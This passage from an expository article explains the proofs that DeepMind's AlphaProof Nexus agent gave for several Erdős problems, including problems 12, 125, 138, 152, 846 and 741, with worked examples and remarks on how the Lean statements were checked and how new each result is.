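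The agent rules this out by building each block from a set with no three equally spaced members. It uses a function *f* whose value is found by writing a number in binary and reading the digits in base 3. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and 101 in base 3 is 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, so *f*(5) = 10. The values of *f* from *f*(0) to *f*(7) are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12 and 13.

To see why no three of these values are equally spaced, suppose that 2*f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) + *f*(*z*). In base 3, the left side has only the digits 0 and 2. On the right, *f*(*y*) and *f*(*z*) have only the digits 0 and 1, so they add without carrying, and their sum has a 1 wherever their digits differ. Since the left side has no 1s, their digits never differ, and *y* = *z*.

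Block *i* then consists of the numbers

$$P_i+V_i\,f(y),\qquad y=0,1,\dots,X_i-1,$$

where *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is the size of the block. If three elements satisfied 2*a* = *b* + *c*, the *P*<sub>*i*</sub> would cancel, and so would the factor *V*<sub>*i*</sub>. What remained would be three equally spaced values of *f*, which don't exist.

### Part (i): counting the elements

The last job is to choose the sizes so that the set stays dense enough across the gaps. The agent's choice is

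$$Y_i=3^{(i+20)^3},\qquad P_i=10\,V_iY_i+C_i,\qquad X_i=\left\lfloor\sqrt{P_{i+1}}\right\rfloor.$$

The important choice is the number of elements in each block. It is the square root of the *next* block's starting point, rounded down, so each block has enough elements for the whole gap that follows it.

A block with that many elements must also be narrow. If *f*(*y*) is below *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, the block is shorter than *V*<sub>*i*</sub>*Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is at most a tenth of *P*<sub>*i*</sub>. Write *k* for (*i* + 20)³. A number *y* below 2<sup>*k*</sup> has at most *k* binary digits, so *f*(*y*) is below 3<sup>*k*</sup>, which is *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>. It is therefore enough for √*P*<sub>*i*+1</sub> to be at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>, which means that *P*<sub>*i*+1</sub> is at most 4<sup>*k*</sup>. The main factor in *P*<sub>*i*+1</sub> is 3 to the power (*i* + 21)³, and that exponent is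 at most about 15% larger than *k*. Since 4<sup>*k*</sup> is roughly 3<sup>1.26*k*</sup>, it is larger than *P*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, even with the much smaller factor 10*V*<sub>*i*+1</sub> included.

If *N* lies in the gap after block *i*, then *A*(*N*) is at least *X*<sub>*i*</sub>, the square root of *P*<sub>*i*+1</sub> rounded down. Since *N* is below *P*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, this is at least about √*N*. If *N* lies inside block *i*, the previous block alone contributes about √*P*<sub>*i*</sub> elements. Since *N* is below 1.1*P*<sub>*i*</sub>, this is at least about 0.95√*N*. (The published proof uses the weaker bound √*N*/√2, which is enough.) The smallest element of the set has thousands of digits, but part (i) concerns only large *N*, so the proof is complete.

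### Part (ii): points on a sphere

The function *f* takes too few values for part (ii): 2<sup>*k*</sup> below 3<sup>*k*</sup>, or about *M*<sup>0.63</sup> below *M*. To refute the guess of Erdős and Sárközi, the agent needed sets with at least *N*<sup>1−*c*</sup> elements up to *N* for every large *N*, with *c* > 0 arbitrarily small.

It kept the remainders and replaced *f* with a denser set of a type that goes back to Felix Behrend. The construction starts with the *m*<sup>*d*</sup> points whose *d* coordinates are all whole numbers from 1 to *m*. The square of each point's distance from the origin is a whole number no larger than *dm*², so the points lie on at most *dm*² spheres, and some sphere contains at least *m*<sup>*d*</sup>/(*dm*²) of them. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two places, so no point on the sphere is halfway between two others.

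The construction turns each point into a number by reading its coordinates as digits in base 2*m* + 1. For instance, (1, 7), (5, 5) and (7, 1) all lie on the circle with squared radius 50. With *m* = 7 the base is 15, and taking the first coordinate as the units digit gives 106, 80 and 22. The base is large enough that adding two of these numbers never causes a carry, so three equally spaced numbers would give three equally spaced points on the sphere. Putting the same extra digit at the front of every number keeps the block narrow.

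With many coordinates, the set has about *M*<sup>0.91</sup> members below *M* when *m* is 1,000, and about *M*<sup>0.95</sup> when *m* is a million. The agent chooses *m* large enough for the given *c* and lets the number of coordinates grow as (*k* + 10)⁴ from block to block. The ratio of consecutive fourth powers is close to 1, so the gaps between blocks lower the exponent only slightly, and *A*(*N*) stays above *N*<sup>1−*c*</sup> for all large *N*.

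Tsoukalas and colleagues state the theorem for a single set that works for every *c*. Their proof fixes *c* first and gives a different set for each *c*, which is enough to answer part (ii). The construction does not conflict with the results of Schoen and Baier, because all the elements of a block share a prime factor.

Both questions had been open for 56 years, but an answer to (ii) also answers (i), because a set with at least *N*<sup>0.9</sup> elements up to *N* has more than √*N*. Tsoukalas and colleagues point this out, and list both because the agent proved them separately.

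### A step the proofs didn't need

Both proofs exclude 2*a* = *b* + *c* unnecessarily, since the rule only concerns *b* and *c* that are larger than *a*, which makes *b* + *c* larger than 2*a*. For example, the numbers 310, 325 and 340 in the table's second block are equally spaced, but they don't break the rule because the middle one is not the smallest. So neither *f* nor the sphere is necessary, and a block can contain every number in its range that has the right remainders.

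Sets without equally spaced triples do matter in a related problem. Erdős and Sárközi first considered a rule in which *a* need not be the smallest of the three, and found that it reduced to exactly such sets. It is unknown whether the agent's idea came from there. Tsoukalas and colleagues present the combination of the Chinese Remainder Theorem with these sets as an example of a sophisticated construction, but the proof doesn't need the sets. Lean accepts the superfluous step because it checks only that each step is valid.

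The remaining construction looks a lot like the blocks of 1970. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that after DeepMind shared the solutions, someone pointed out that a minor adjustment to the original construction answers both questions. One adjustment that works replaces the huge factorials with the products *V*<sub>*i*</sub>, uses the remainders in the table, and starts block *i* near 2<sup>*i*³</sup>. A block from *P*<sub>*i*</sub> to 1.1*P*<sub>*i*</sub> has about *P*<sub>*i*</sub>/(10*V*<sub>*i*</sub>) elements. Written as a power of 2, this number has an exponent of at least *i*³ minus a constant multiple of *i*². The exponent for the start of the next block is roughly *i*³ + 3*i*². For large *i*, these differences are small compared with *i*³, so for every *c* > 0, this one set has more than *N*<sup>1−*c*</sup> elements up to *N* once *N* is large enough.

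This proof of both parts fits in one paragraph, and its main idea had already appeared on the page where Erdős and Sárközi wrote that they could not do better. On this evidence, I would not call the problem deep.

Yet Elsholtz and Planitzer, who worked on exactly this question, did not find the adjustment, and nobody seems to have published it before the agent's proofs appeared.

### Part (iii) is still open

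The adjusted set does not settle the question about the sum of reciprocals, because its own sum is finite. Block *i* has about *P*<sub>*i*</sub>/(10*V*<sub>*i*</sub>) elements, each close to *P*<sub>*i*</sub> in size, so its reciprocals add up to about 1/(10*V*<sub>*i*</sub>). That is 1/30 for the first block, 1/150 for the second and 1/1,050 for the third, and the total over all blocks is less than 0.05. Each new block adds a new prime, and the share of numbers available to the block shrinks too fast for the total to grow without limit.

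Erdős and Sárközi suspected that the total is finite for every set, and that a single constant bounds it for all of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that part (iii) "seems difficult". According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it was still unsolved in August 2026.

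## Erdős problem 125: adding numbers with restricted digits in bases 3 and 4

Problem 125 is also about density, but this time there is no set to invent, because the question specifies one. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, and let *B* be the numbers whose base-4 form does the same:

- *A*: 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, 28, 30, 31, 36, 37, 39, 40, 81, …
- *B*: 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, 65, 68, 69, 80, 81, 84, 85, 256, …

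The set *A* + *B* contains every number you can get by adding a member of *A* to a member of *B*. For example, 7 = 3 + 4 and 33 = 12 + 21 belong to it. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked in 1996 whether *A* + *B* has positive density. Hasler and Melfi (2024), in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*, credit Erdős with conjecturing in 1996 that it does.

The guess seems plausible at first. Every number from 0 to 61 is in *A* + *B*. Below one million, *A* has 8,192 members and *B* has 1,024, which makes more than 8 million pairs for little more than a million possible sums. Melfi proved in 2001 that *A* + *B* has at least a positive constant times *x*<sup>0.965</sup> members up to *x*, and he and Hasler later raised the exponent to 0.9777. That doesn't settle the density, because *x*<sup>0.9777</sup> divided by *x* shrinks to 0 as *x* grows, though very slowly. Hasler and Melfi also showed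 that the lower density is at most 1015/1458, or about 0.70.

DeepMind's agent proved that the lower density of *A* + *B* is 0. This means that for any positive share, however small, there are arbitrarily large *N* for which *A* + *B* contains less than that share of the numbers up to *N*.

### Gaps below the powers

The first numbers missing from *A* + *B* are 62 and 63. The next member of *A* after 40 (1111 in base 3) is 81, and the next member of *B* after 21 (111 in base 4) is 64. Every sum is therefore either at most 40 + 21 = 61 or at least 64.

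The same thing happens wherever a power of 3 and a power of 4 lie close together. The largest member of *A* below 3<sup>*k*</sup> is (3<sup>*k*</sup> − 1)/2, just under half of 3<sup>*k*</sup>. The largest member of *B* below 4<sup>*m*</sup> is (4<sup>*m*</sup> − 1)/3, just under a third of 4<sup>*m*</sup>. If the two powers are nearly equal, the sums of members below them reach only about 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of the way to the powers, so *A* + *B* has no members in about the last sixth. For 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, the largest such sum is 121 + 85 = 206, so *A* + *B* has no members from 207 to 242.

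A single gap does not change the density of an infinite set. The agent's proof works because rough copies of the gap recur among larger numbers, and because there are always closer pairs of powers of 3 and 4, which create further gaps in what is left.

### Splitting the digits

Choose *k* and *m*, and suppose that 3<sup>*k*</sup> is smaller than 4<sup>*m*</sup>. (If the power of 4 is smaller, the two sets swap roles.) Cut off the last *k* base-3 digits of a number *a* in *A*, and the last *m* base-4 digits of a number *b* in *B*. This gives

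$$a=3^k s+t,\qquad b=4^m u+v,$$

where *s* and *u* are the top parts and *t* and *v* are the bottom parts. All the digits are still 0 or 1, so *s* and *t* belong to *A*, and *u* and *v* belong to *B*. Adding the two numbers and collecting the multiples of 3<sup>*k*</sup> gives

$$a+b=3^k(s+u)+c,\qquad c=(4^m-3^k)\,u+t+v.$$

With 243 and 256, for example, take *a* = 982 = 243 × 4 + 10 and *b* = 261 = 256 × 1 + 5. Their sum is 1,243 = 243 × 5 + 28. The 5 is the sum of the top parts, 4 and 1. The 28 is the sum of the bottom parts, 10 and 5, plus 13, the difference between 256 and 243.

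Now count the members of *A* + *B* below a large number 3<sup>*k*</sup>*N*<sub>0</sub>, where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the scale the argument starts from. For each of them, *s* + *u* is a member of *A* + *B* below *N*<sub>0</sub>. The remainder *c* is a whole number from 0 to at most

$$C=(4^m-3^k)N_0+\frac{3^k-1}{2}+\frac{4^m-1}{3}.$$

The values of *s* + *u* and *c* together determine the sum, so there are at most *C* + 1 sums for each member of *A* + *B* below *N*<sub>0</sub>. Write *D*(*N*) for the share of the *N* numbers from 0 to *N* − 1 that belong to *A* + *B*. Dividing the count by 3<sup>*k*</sup>*N*<sub>0</sub> gives

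$$D(3^kN_0)\le \frac{C+1}{3^k}\,D(N_0).$$

When the fraction (*C* + 1)/3<sup>*k*</sup> is below 1, the share at the larger scale is at most that fraction of the share at *N*<sub>0</sub>.

### What 243 and 256 can do

Starting from *N*<sub>0</sub> = 1, *C* is 13 + 121 + 85 = 219, and the factor is 220/243, or about 0.91, so at most 220 of the first 243 numbers are sums. The true limit is 207, because none of the numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. The bound of 220 is slightly loose because it allows *u* to equal *N*<sub>0</sub>, when *u* can't exceed *N*<sub>0</sub> − 1.

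With *N*<sub>0</sub> = 3, the first term of *C* grows to 39 and the factor becomes 246/243, which is above 1, so the bound proves nothing. This happens because the copies of the pattern shift by 13 places relative to the multiples of 243 each time the top part of *b* goes up by 1. After three steps they have shifted 39 places, which is more than the gap's length of 36. Using *N*<sub>0</sub> − 1 in the bound would only postpone the failure to *N*<sub>0</sub> = 4.

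A larger starting scale therefore needs a closer pair of powers. The next one is 3<sup>24</sup>, about 282 billion, and 4<sup>19</sup>, about 275 billion. For much larger scales the powers become enormous:

| Starting scale | Powers | Difference | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3<sup>5</sup> and 4<sup>4</sup> | 5.3% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 3<sup>5</sup> and 4<sup>4</sup> | 5.3% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 3<sup>24</sup> and 4<sup>19</sup> | 2.7% | 0.93 |
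| 243 | 3<sup>665</sup> and 4<sup>527</sup> | 0.0044% | 0.84 |

As the difference shrinks, the factor approaches 5/6, the share left over by a gap that covers the last sixth.

### Why there is always a closer pair

Apart from 1, no power of 3 equals a power of 4, since one is odd and the other even. It follows that log 4/log 3, which is about 1.2619, is irrational. But the ratio of 4<sup>*m*</sup> to 3<sup>*k*</sup> is close to 1 whenever *m* times log 4/log 3 is close to the whole number *k*.

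Dirichlet's approximation theorem guarantees that some multiples of 1.2619… are as close as you like to a whole number. The parts after the decimal point of the first 101 multiples are 101 points between 0 and 1. If you divide that range into 100 equal pieces, two of the points must share a piece. Subtracting one of their multiples from the other gives another multiple of 1.2619…, which is within 1/100 of a whole number. With a million pieces and a million and one multiples, the same argument gets within a millionth.

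So for any starting scale *N*<sub>0</sub>, some pair of powers is close enough to make the factor at most 0.99, which is enough for the agent's proof. Repeating the step gives a sequence of larger and larger scales, where the share at each scale is at most 0.99 times the share at the previous one. After *r* rounds the share is at most 0.99<sup>*r*</sup>, which tends to 0, so the lower density is 0.

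The first round runs from 1 to 243. The second needs the pair in the last row of the table and ends at a number with 320 digits. Even there, the proof guarantees only that the share is at most 0.91 × 0.84, or about 76%. With factors close to 5/6, it would take about 26 rounds to push the bound below 1%. Because the scales grow so fast, computing small cases would not have helped much, and a set can look very full up to any number that a computer could reach.

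The argument uses only digits, counting and a theorem from the 1840s, but the problem had received recent attention. Two specialists published on this exact set in 2024 and showed only that its lower density is at most 0.70.

A more general version of the 1996 question, for other bases, is whether the sums have positive density whenever the sets together have enough members. Melfi found that this fails for bases 3, 9 and 81, and suggested that it holds if no two bases share a factor. Since 3 and 4 share none, the proof also refutes this suggestion, at least for lower density.

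### The upper density

The proof controls the share only at its chosen scales, which can be as far apart as 243 and a number with 320 digits. At most scales no suitable pair of powers is nearby, so the inequality gives no useful information. A low share at one scale doesn't prevent a recovery soon afterwards. Even if *A* + *B* had almost no members up to *N*, it could in principle contain every number from *N* to 2*N*, which would bring the share back to about one half at 2*N*.

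Two possibilities therefore remain, as Tsoukalas and colleagues note, citing the discussion on Bloom's site. If the upper density is also 0, then *A* + *B* has natural density 0. If it is positive, the share rises and falls forever and there is no natural density. Nobody seems to have determined which is true since then.

### Two questions that the agent first answered in the wrong form

The 1996 question refers only to "positive density", but a Lean statement has to specify natural, lower or upper density. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the documentation page for another problem about sums, has a separate expression for each: `HasPosDensity`, `0 < lowerDensity` and `0 < upperDensity`.

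The first version of problem 125 used natural density, and the agent settled it before receiving the corrected version, which used lower density. The answer is no in both cases, but the first result is much weaker. If the set's share swung between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, the answer to the first version would still be no, although the set would not be thin in any ordinary sense. A single round of the proof, applied at a large enough scale, rules out a positive natural density, because a share that has nearly settled can't then drop by 1%. Ruling out a positive lower density requires the full repeated argument.

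Changing the type of density reversed the answer to the first part of problem 741. The question is whether every set *A* for which *A* + *A* has positive density can be split into two parts, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, so that *A*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub> both have positive density. The agent disproved this for natural density. Bloom then observed that Erdős probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that version.

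A counterexample for natural density, adapted from a construction the agent used for the second part of the problem, shows how the two readings differ. The set *A* contains every whole number from 0 up, except in certain ranges. From 550 to 1,200 it contains only 1,000, from 55,000 to 120,000 it contains only 100,000, and the pattern continues, multiplying by 100 each time. Every whole number is a sum of two members of *A*, so *A* + *A* has density 1. But a sum between 1,100 and 1,200 must have a term of at least 550, and the only one available is 1,000. Sums between 110,000 and 120,000 likewise need 100,000.

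However you split this set, at least one part lacks infinitely many of these lone survivors. The sums within that part therefore miss infinitely many whole stretches, such as 110,000 to 120,000. Their share falls by about a twelfth across each stretch, so it never settles on a positive value, which means these sums have no positive natural density. The drops don't affect upper density, which depends only on the highest level the share keeps returning to.

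The disproof was mathematically correct, but it relied on the requirement that the share converge to a limit, which Erdős probably never meant to impose. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic for the right interpretation. That seems fair, since a reader can see at once that the counterexample depends on the choice of density.

### Checking the statements

After Lean and SafeVerify have accepted a result, the main remaining risk is that the proven statement differs from the original question. No further computer check of the proof can remove this risk, because the original question exists only in ordinary language.

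Searching hundreds of statements increases this risk. A faulty statement is often easier than the real problem, so an automatic prover tends to succeed on the faulty ones first. If 3% of the 353 Erdős statements had contained a mistake that made them easy, the agent could have produced about eleven worthless solutions, more than the nine that DeepMind reported. The solved statements therefore need much closer checking than the average statement in the collection.

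Tsoukalas and colleagues credit five of the paper's twenty authors with validating the solutions: Tsoukalas, Moritz Firsching, Gergely Bérczi, Arun Suggala and Adam Zsolt Wagner. Firsching is also the first author of the *Formal Conjectures* paper. Several of the five helped write the proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which requires a person to spell out what the theorem claims. DeepMind also posted solutions in the comment threads of Bloom's catalogue, where people with no stake in the system could object. Bloom's remark about upper density is the kind of correction this outside review can produce.

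Working out what Erdős meant may still require some historical research, since he often asked the same question more than once in different words. Bloom faced this when Aristotle solved the neighbouring problem 124. In an archived Lean community chat, he confirmed that the proof was correct and that it answered a problem "asked by Erdős in at least one source". He added that this problem had turned out to be very easy.

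Readers also need to check which version a label refers to. In Google DeepMind's documentation, `erdos_741.parts.i` is the natural-density statement, with the answer "false", but in the repository of AlphaProof Nexus results, the file of that name contains the proof for upper density, where the answer is yes.

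## The other six Erdős results, and how new each one was

Problems 12 and 125 account for three of the nine Lean statements that AlphaProof Nexus settled. The other six come from five more entries in Bloom's catalogue:

| Statement | Year | What the agent proved |
|---|---|---|
| 138 (variant) | 1981 | The difference between consecutive van der Waerden numbers tends to infinity |
| 152 | 1994 | Large Sidon sets have many isolated sums |
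| 846 | 1992 | A condition on finite groups of points does not let you split an infinite set into finitely many parts with no three points on a line |
| 741 (i) | 1994 | Every set whose sums have positive upper density splits into two sets with the same property |
| 741 (ii) | 1994 | Some set whose sums include every number has no split in which both parts have sums with bounded gaps |
| 26 (variant) | 1995 | For some set with an infinite sum of reciprocals, no shift makes its multiples cover three quarters of the integers |

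Of the seven numbered problems behind the nine statements, 12 and 138 remain open. For 138, the agent solved a side question that Erdős attached to a harder one. For 26, it solved a variant that Tsoukalas and colleagues note Erdős never posed. Imre Ruzsa had already answered the original question. The agent took the other four problems, 125, 152, 741 and 846, from open to solved. An OpenAI model also solved 846.

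### Problem 138: van der Waerden numbers

If you color each number from 1 to 9 red or blue, three equally spaced numbers will always have the same color. With 1 to 8, you can avoid this by making 1, 2, 5 and 6 red and the rest blue. The van der Waerden number *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* for which every red and blue coloring of 1 to *N* contains *k* equally spaced numbers of one color. So *W*(3) is 9, and the next three values are 35, 178 and 1,132.

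Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927 that such an *N* exists for every *k*. The main question in problem 138 is how fast *W*(*k*) grows. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof that the *k*th root of *W*(*k*) tends to infinity, according to a copy of Bloom's entry on the website Prime Reboot. For the four values above, the root is about 2.1, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2. In 1981 Erdős also asked whether the ratio *W*(*k* + 1)/*W*(*k*) tends to infinity, and whether the difference *W*(*k* + 1) − *W*(*k*) does. The agent answered the question about the difference by proving that

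$$W(k+1)\ge W(k)+k.$$

The proof starts from a coloring of the numbers up to *W*(*k*) − 1 that has no *k* equally spaced numbers of one color. Such a coloring exists because *W*(*k*) is the smallest number for which there is none. The proof then adds *k* more numbers, one at a time, and colors each one red unless that would complete *k* + 1 equally spaced red numbers, in which case it colors the number blue.

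This fails at a number *x* only if blue is impossible too. Then *k* red numbers lead up to *x* in equal steps of *r*, and *k* blue numbers lead up to it in equal steps of *b*. The original coloring contains no such rows, so each row includes at least one added number. At most *k* − 1 added numbers come before *x*, so *r* and *b* are at most *k* − 1. Both rows therefore contain *x* − *rb*, which is *b* steps back along the red row and *r* steps back along the blue one. With steps of 2 and 3, for instance, the rows meet six places before *x*. A number can't be both red and blue, so the coloring never fails.

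Here is what the inequality guarantees for the known values:

| *k* | *W*(*k*) | Guaranteed *W*(*k* + 1) | Actual *W*(*k* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | at least 12 | 35 |
| 4 | 35 | at least 39 | 178 |
| 5 | 178 | at least 183 | 1,132 |

The guarantee is very weak. Applying it repeatedly shows only that *W*(*k*) is at least about *k*²/2, whereas Kozik and Shabanov had already proved a lower bound proportional to 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Their bound means the steps are enormous on average, but it leaves open the possibility of occasional tiny steps at arbitrarily large *k*, which the agent's proof rules out. The proof doesn't help with the ratio or with the $500 question.

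After DeepMind posted the solution, Bloom pointed out in the comment thread that the argument generalizes. Let *W*(*k*, *l*) be the smallest *N* that forces either *k* equally spaced red numbers or *l* equally spaced blue ones. Then *W*(*k* + 1, *l* + 1) is at least *W*(*k*, *l*) plus the smaller of *k* and *l*. Bloom also asked what the method can prove for more than two colors. A gain of *k* carries over immediately because any two of the blocked colors already clash, so the interesting question is whether extra colors allow a larger gain.

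The bound can be improved slightly even with two colors. The rows still meet if *r* and *b* are as large as *k*, so you can add one more number and get *W*(*k*) + *k* + 1.

Tsoukalas and colleagues cite no earlier proof, so the result seems to be new. But the proof is so short that few people can have seriously looked for one in 45 years. People who worked on van der Waerden numbers probably focused on the growth rate, which matters more and carried a prize.

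### Problem 152: isolated sums

A Sidon set is a set of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 3} is not one, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. If you start from 1 and always add the smallest larger number that keeps the set Sidon, you get 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025) traces this sequence further.

The first six of these numbers have 21 sums, if you include doubles such as 1 + 1:

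2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, **12**, 14, 15, 16, 17, 21, 22, 23, 25, 26, **29**, **34**, **42**

The four in bold are isolated, meaning that neither the number before nor the number after is a sum. Problem 152 is whether a Sidon set must have as many isolated sums as you like once it is large enough. Bloom added in his entry that the number might even grow in proportion to *n*², where *n* is the size of the set. It can't grow faster than that, because there are only *n*(*n* + 1)/2 sums.

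The agent proved that it does grow this fast. Every Sidon set of *n* elements has at least

$$\frac{n^2-100n-16}{16}$$

isolated sums. For *n* up to 100 this number is negative, so the theorem gives no information. At *n* = 200 it is 1,249, out of 20,100 sums, and for very large sets it approaches one eighth of all the sums.

The proof compares sums with differences. A Sidon set has about *n*²/2 sums but about *n*² differences, counting negative ones. Two sums that are close together produce differences that are equally close. In the example, 8 + 13 = 21 and 1 + 21 = 22 are neighbors. Rearranging the terms gives 8 − 1 = 7 and 21 − 13 = 8, which are also neighbors. The other ways of pairing the terms give 12 and 13, −8 and −7, and −13 and −12. So each pair of neighboring sums yields four pairs of neighboring differences, and the same holds for sums that are 2 or 3 apart. Close differences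 likewise yield close sums. There are at most a constant times *n* exceptions, which is small compared with *n*².

Suppose that a huge Sidon set had no isolated sums. Every sum would have a neighbor, so there would be at least *n*²/4 neighboring pairs of sums, and therefore about *n*² neighboring pairs of differences. Since there are only about *n*² differences, the number after nearly every difference would also have to be a difference. The differences would therefore form long unbroken runs, with about *n*² pairs that are 2 apart and about *n*² that are 3 apart. There would then be about *n*²/4 pairs of sums at each of the distances 1, 2 and 3.

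The sums can't be arranged in that way. With so few neighboring pairs and no isolated sums, almost all the sums must come in separate blocks of two consecutive numbers, such as 50 and 51. To get *n*²/4 pairs at distance 2, nearly every block must be followed by another with one number missing between them, as in 50, 51, 53, 54, 56, 57. But then each block and the next form two pairs at distance 3, such as 50 and 53, and 51 and 54. That makes about *n*²/2 pairs at distance 3, twice as many as the differences allow.

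The agent's proof replaces this extreme case with inequalities that hold for every Sidon set. They relate the number of pairs at distances 1, 2 and 3 to the number of isolated sums and the number of sums with neighbors on both sides. When you combine them, nearly everything cancels. If *I* is the number of isolated sums, what remains is

$$16I+100n+16\ \ge\ 8\cdot\frac{n^2}{2}-3n^2=n^2.$$

The term 100*n* is a generous allowance for all the exceptions, and it is the reason that the bound is useless for small sets.

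Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152*, the documentation page in Formal Conjectures, credits the agent with solving both the original question and the stronger version with *n*². No earlier or parallel solution seems to be known, but there is little sign that anybody had been trying to find one. In December 2025 Bloom's entry cited no partial results, and no user of the site had marked the problem as difficult, tractable or one they were working on. The proof is still the most inventive of the six, because it depends on finding a particular combination of inequalities in which the unwanted terms disappear.

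### Problem 846: turning triangles into lines

Suppose an infinite set of points in the plane is a union of ten sets, none of which has three points on a line. Among any *n* points of the whole set, at least *n*/10 come from the same one of the ten sets, so no three of those are on a line. Erdős, Jaroslav Nešetřil and Vojtěch Rödl asked about the converse. If every choice of *n* points contains some fixed share with no three on a line, must the whole set be a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line?

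The answer is no, and the counterexample comes from a network. Take an infinite list of numbers as the vertices and join every two of them by an edge. Then turn the edge between *a* and *b* into the point

$$(a+b,\ a^2+ab+b^2).$$

The three edges of a triangle always become three points on one line. For the triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 4, the points are (3, 7), (5, 21) and (6, 28). The second point is 2 across and 14 up from the first, and the third is 1 across and 7 up from the second, so the slope is 7 both times. In general, the slope is the sum of the three vertices, here 1 + 2 + 4.

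The formula has a geometric explanation. If each vertex *t* is the point (*t*, *t*², *t*³) in three-dimensional space, then moving from *a* to *b* changes the second coordinate *a* + *b* times as much as the first, and the third *a*² + *ab* + *b*² times as much. The point in the plane therefore gives the direction of the edge in space. The three sides of a triangle lie in one flat plane in space, so the points for their directions lie on a line.

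Three edges that don't form a triangle must not give three points on a line. If the vertices were the numbers 1 to 6, the edges 1–6, 2–5 and 3–4 would break this rule, because all three points would have first coordinate 7 and so lie on a vertical line. The agent avoided this by making the vertices grow extremely fast. The *n*th one is 100 to the power 4<sup>*n*</sup>, so the first three have 8, 32 and 128 zeros. In any equation that would put three points on a line, the largest vertex outweighs everything else, so the equation fails unless the edges form a triangle.

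The question about points is now a question about triangles in a network. Any *n* points correspond to *n* edges. We can split their vertices into two groups by placing them one at a time, each in the group that contains fewer of its neighbors already placed. At least half of the edges then run between the groups. These edges contain no triangle, because two of a triangle's three corners would have to be in the same group. So we can always choose at least *n*/2 of the points with no three on a line, as the condition requires.

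Splitting all the points into finitely many sets amounts to coloring the edges, one color per set. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a triangle of a single color if the network is large enough. For two colors, six vertices are enough. Each vertex then has five edges, at least three of which share a color, say red. If any edge between the far ends of those three is red, it completes a red triangle. Otherwise, the far ends form a blue triangle. More colors require more vertices, but an infinite network has enough for any finite number of colors. One of the sets therefore contains three points on a line.

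Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant (2026) published essentially the same proof in *On infinite sets with no 3 on a line* in February, three months before DeepMind's preprint, and credited an internal OpenAI model with the construction. The formula for the points is identical. The main difference is that the OpenAI version uses vertices that satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, while DeepMind's uses numbers that grow fast. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the two discoveries as independent, which is plausible because the formula is natural once you think of edges as directions in space.

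The answer both systems found already followed from a theorem that Rödl, one of the three people who had posed the question, published with Christian Reiher and Marcelo Sales in 2024. Rödl noticed this when Putterman and colleagues showed him their proof, and someone on Bloom's site made the same point about DeepMind's solution. The theorem concerns equally spaced triples in a many-dimensional grid whose coordinates are all 1, 2 or 3. Three points of that grid can lie on a line only if they are equally spaced, so the theorem also applies to lines of three points. A suitable projection carries the grid to the plane without creating new lines of three.

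The AI proofs are much shorter than the proof of the 2024 theorem, and they avoid the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a deep result on which it relies. They also give better bounds for the finite version of the question, which asks how many sets you need for *k* points that satisfy the condition with a share of one half. Putterman and colleagues show that some choices of *k* points need at least a constant times log *k*/log log *k* sets. A constant times log *k* is always enough, because you can keep removing half of the remaining points, but the exact growth rate is unknown.

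### Problem 741: splitting a set in two

Both parts of problem 741 concern what happens to the sums *A* + *A* when you split a set *A* into two pieces. For part (i), in the upper-density version that Erdős probably meant, the agent proved that you can always split *A* so that the sums within each piece have positive upper density.

It cut the number line into blocks at points that grow very fast, then put the elements of *A* from odd-numbered blocks in one part and those from even-numbered blocks in the other. Each block is so much longer than all the earlier ones combined that, at its end, the part that received it has almost everything *A* has at that scale. Upper density depends only on what happens at infinitely many scales, so it is enough for this to hold for each part at every other block.

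If *A* has positive upper density, this is enough for the proof. The harder case is a thin set with many sums. One example consists of the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, together with those whose digits are all 0 or 2. Adding one number of each kind gives every possible digit from 0 to 3 without carrying, so every whole number is a sum. Yet the set, including 0, has only 63 elements below 1,000 and 16,383 below 4<sup>13</sup> (about 67 million).

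Suppose that one part so far contains only elements below 1,000, and the other contains every element from 1,000 to 67 million. At most 63 × 16,383 sums, or about a million, involve one of the small elements. All the other numbers up to 67 million must be sums of elements from the second part. The agent's proof uses a cruder count, but it works the same way for every thin set, as long as the next cut is far enough away.

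For part (ii), Erdős wanted a set *A* whose sums cover all the whole numbers, but which you can't split into two parts whose sums both have bounded gaps. The agent built one by removing a zone above each power of 100, from 5.5 to about 11 times that power, and leaving a single survivor in it:

| Zone removed | Survivor | Sums that need the survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 550 to 1,101 | 1,000 | 1,100 and 1,101 |
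| 55,000 to 110,002 | 100,000 | 110,000 to 110,002 |
| 5,500,000 to 11,000,003 | 10,000,000 | 11,000,000 to 11,000,003 |

The sums still reach every number. For example, 700 is 350 + 350, and 1,101 is 1,000 + 101. The agent includes 0 among the terms, so a number already in *A* needs no second term. The rest of the argument matches the natural-density counterexample to part (i). However you split *A*, at least one part lacks infinitely many survivors. With each successive missing survivor, that part's sums miss a longer run of numbers, so their gaps have no bound.

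Tsoukalas and colleagues mention no earlier solution to either part. The technique is familiar, though. It uses scales that grow so fast that each stage overwhelms the ones before it, and the agent used it in seven of its nine proofs, all except those for 138 and 152.

### Problem 26: multiples of a shifted set

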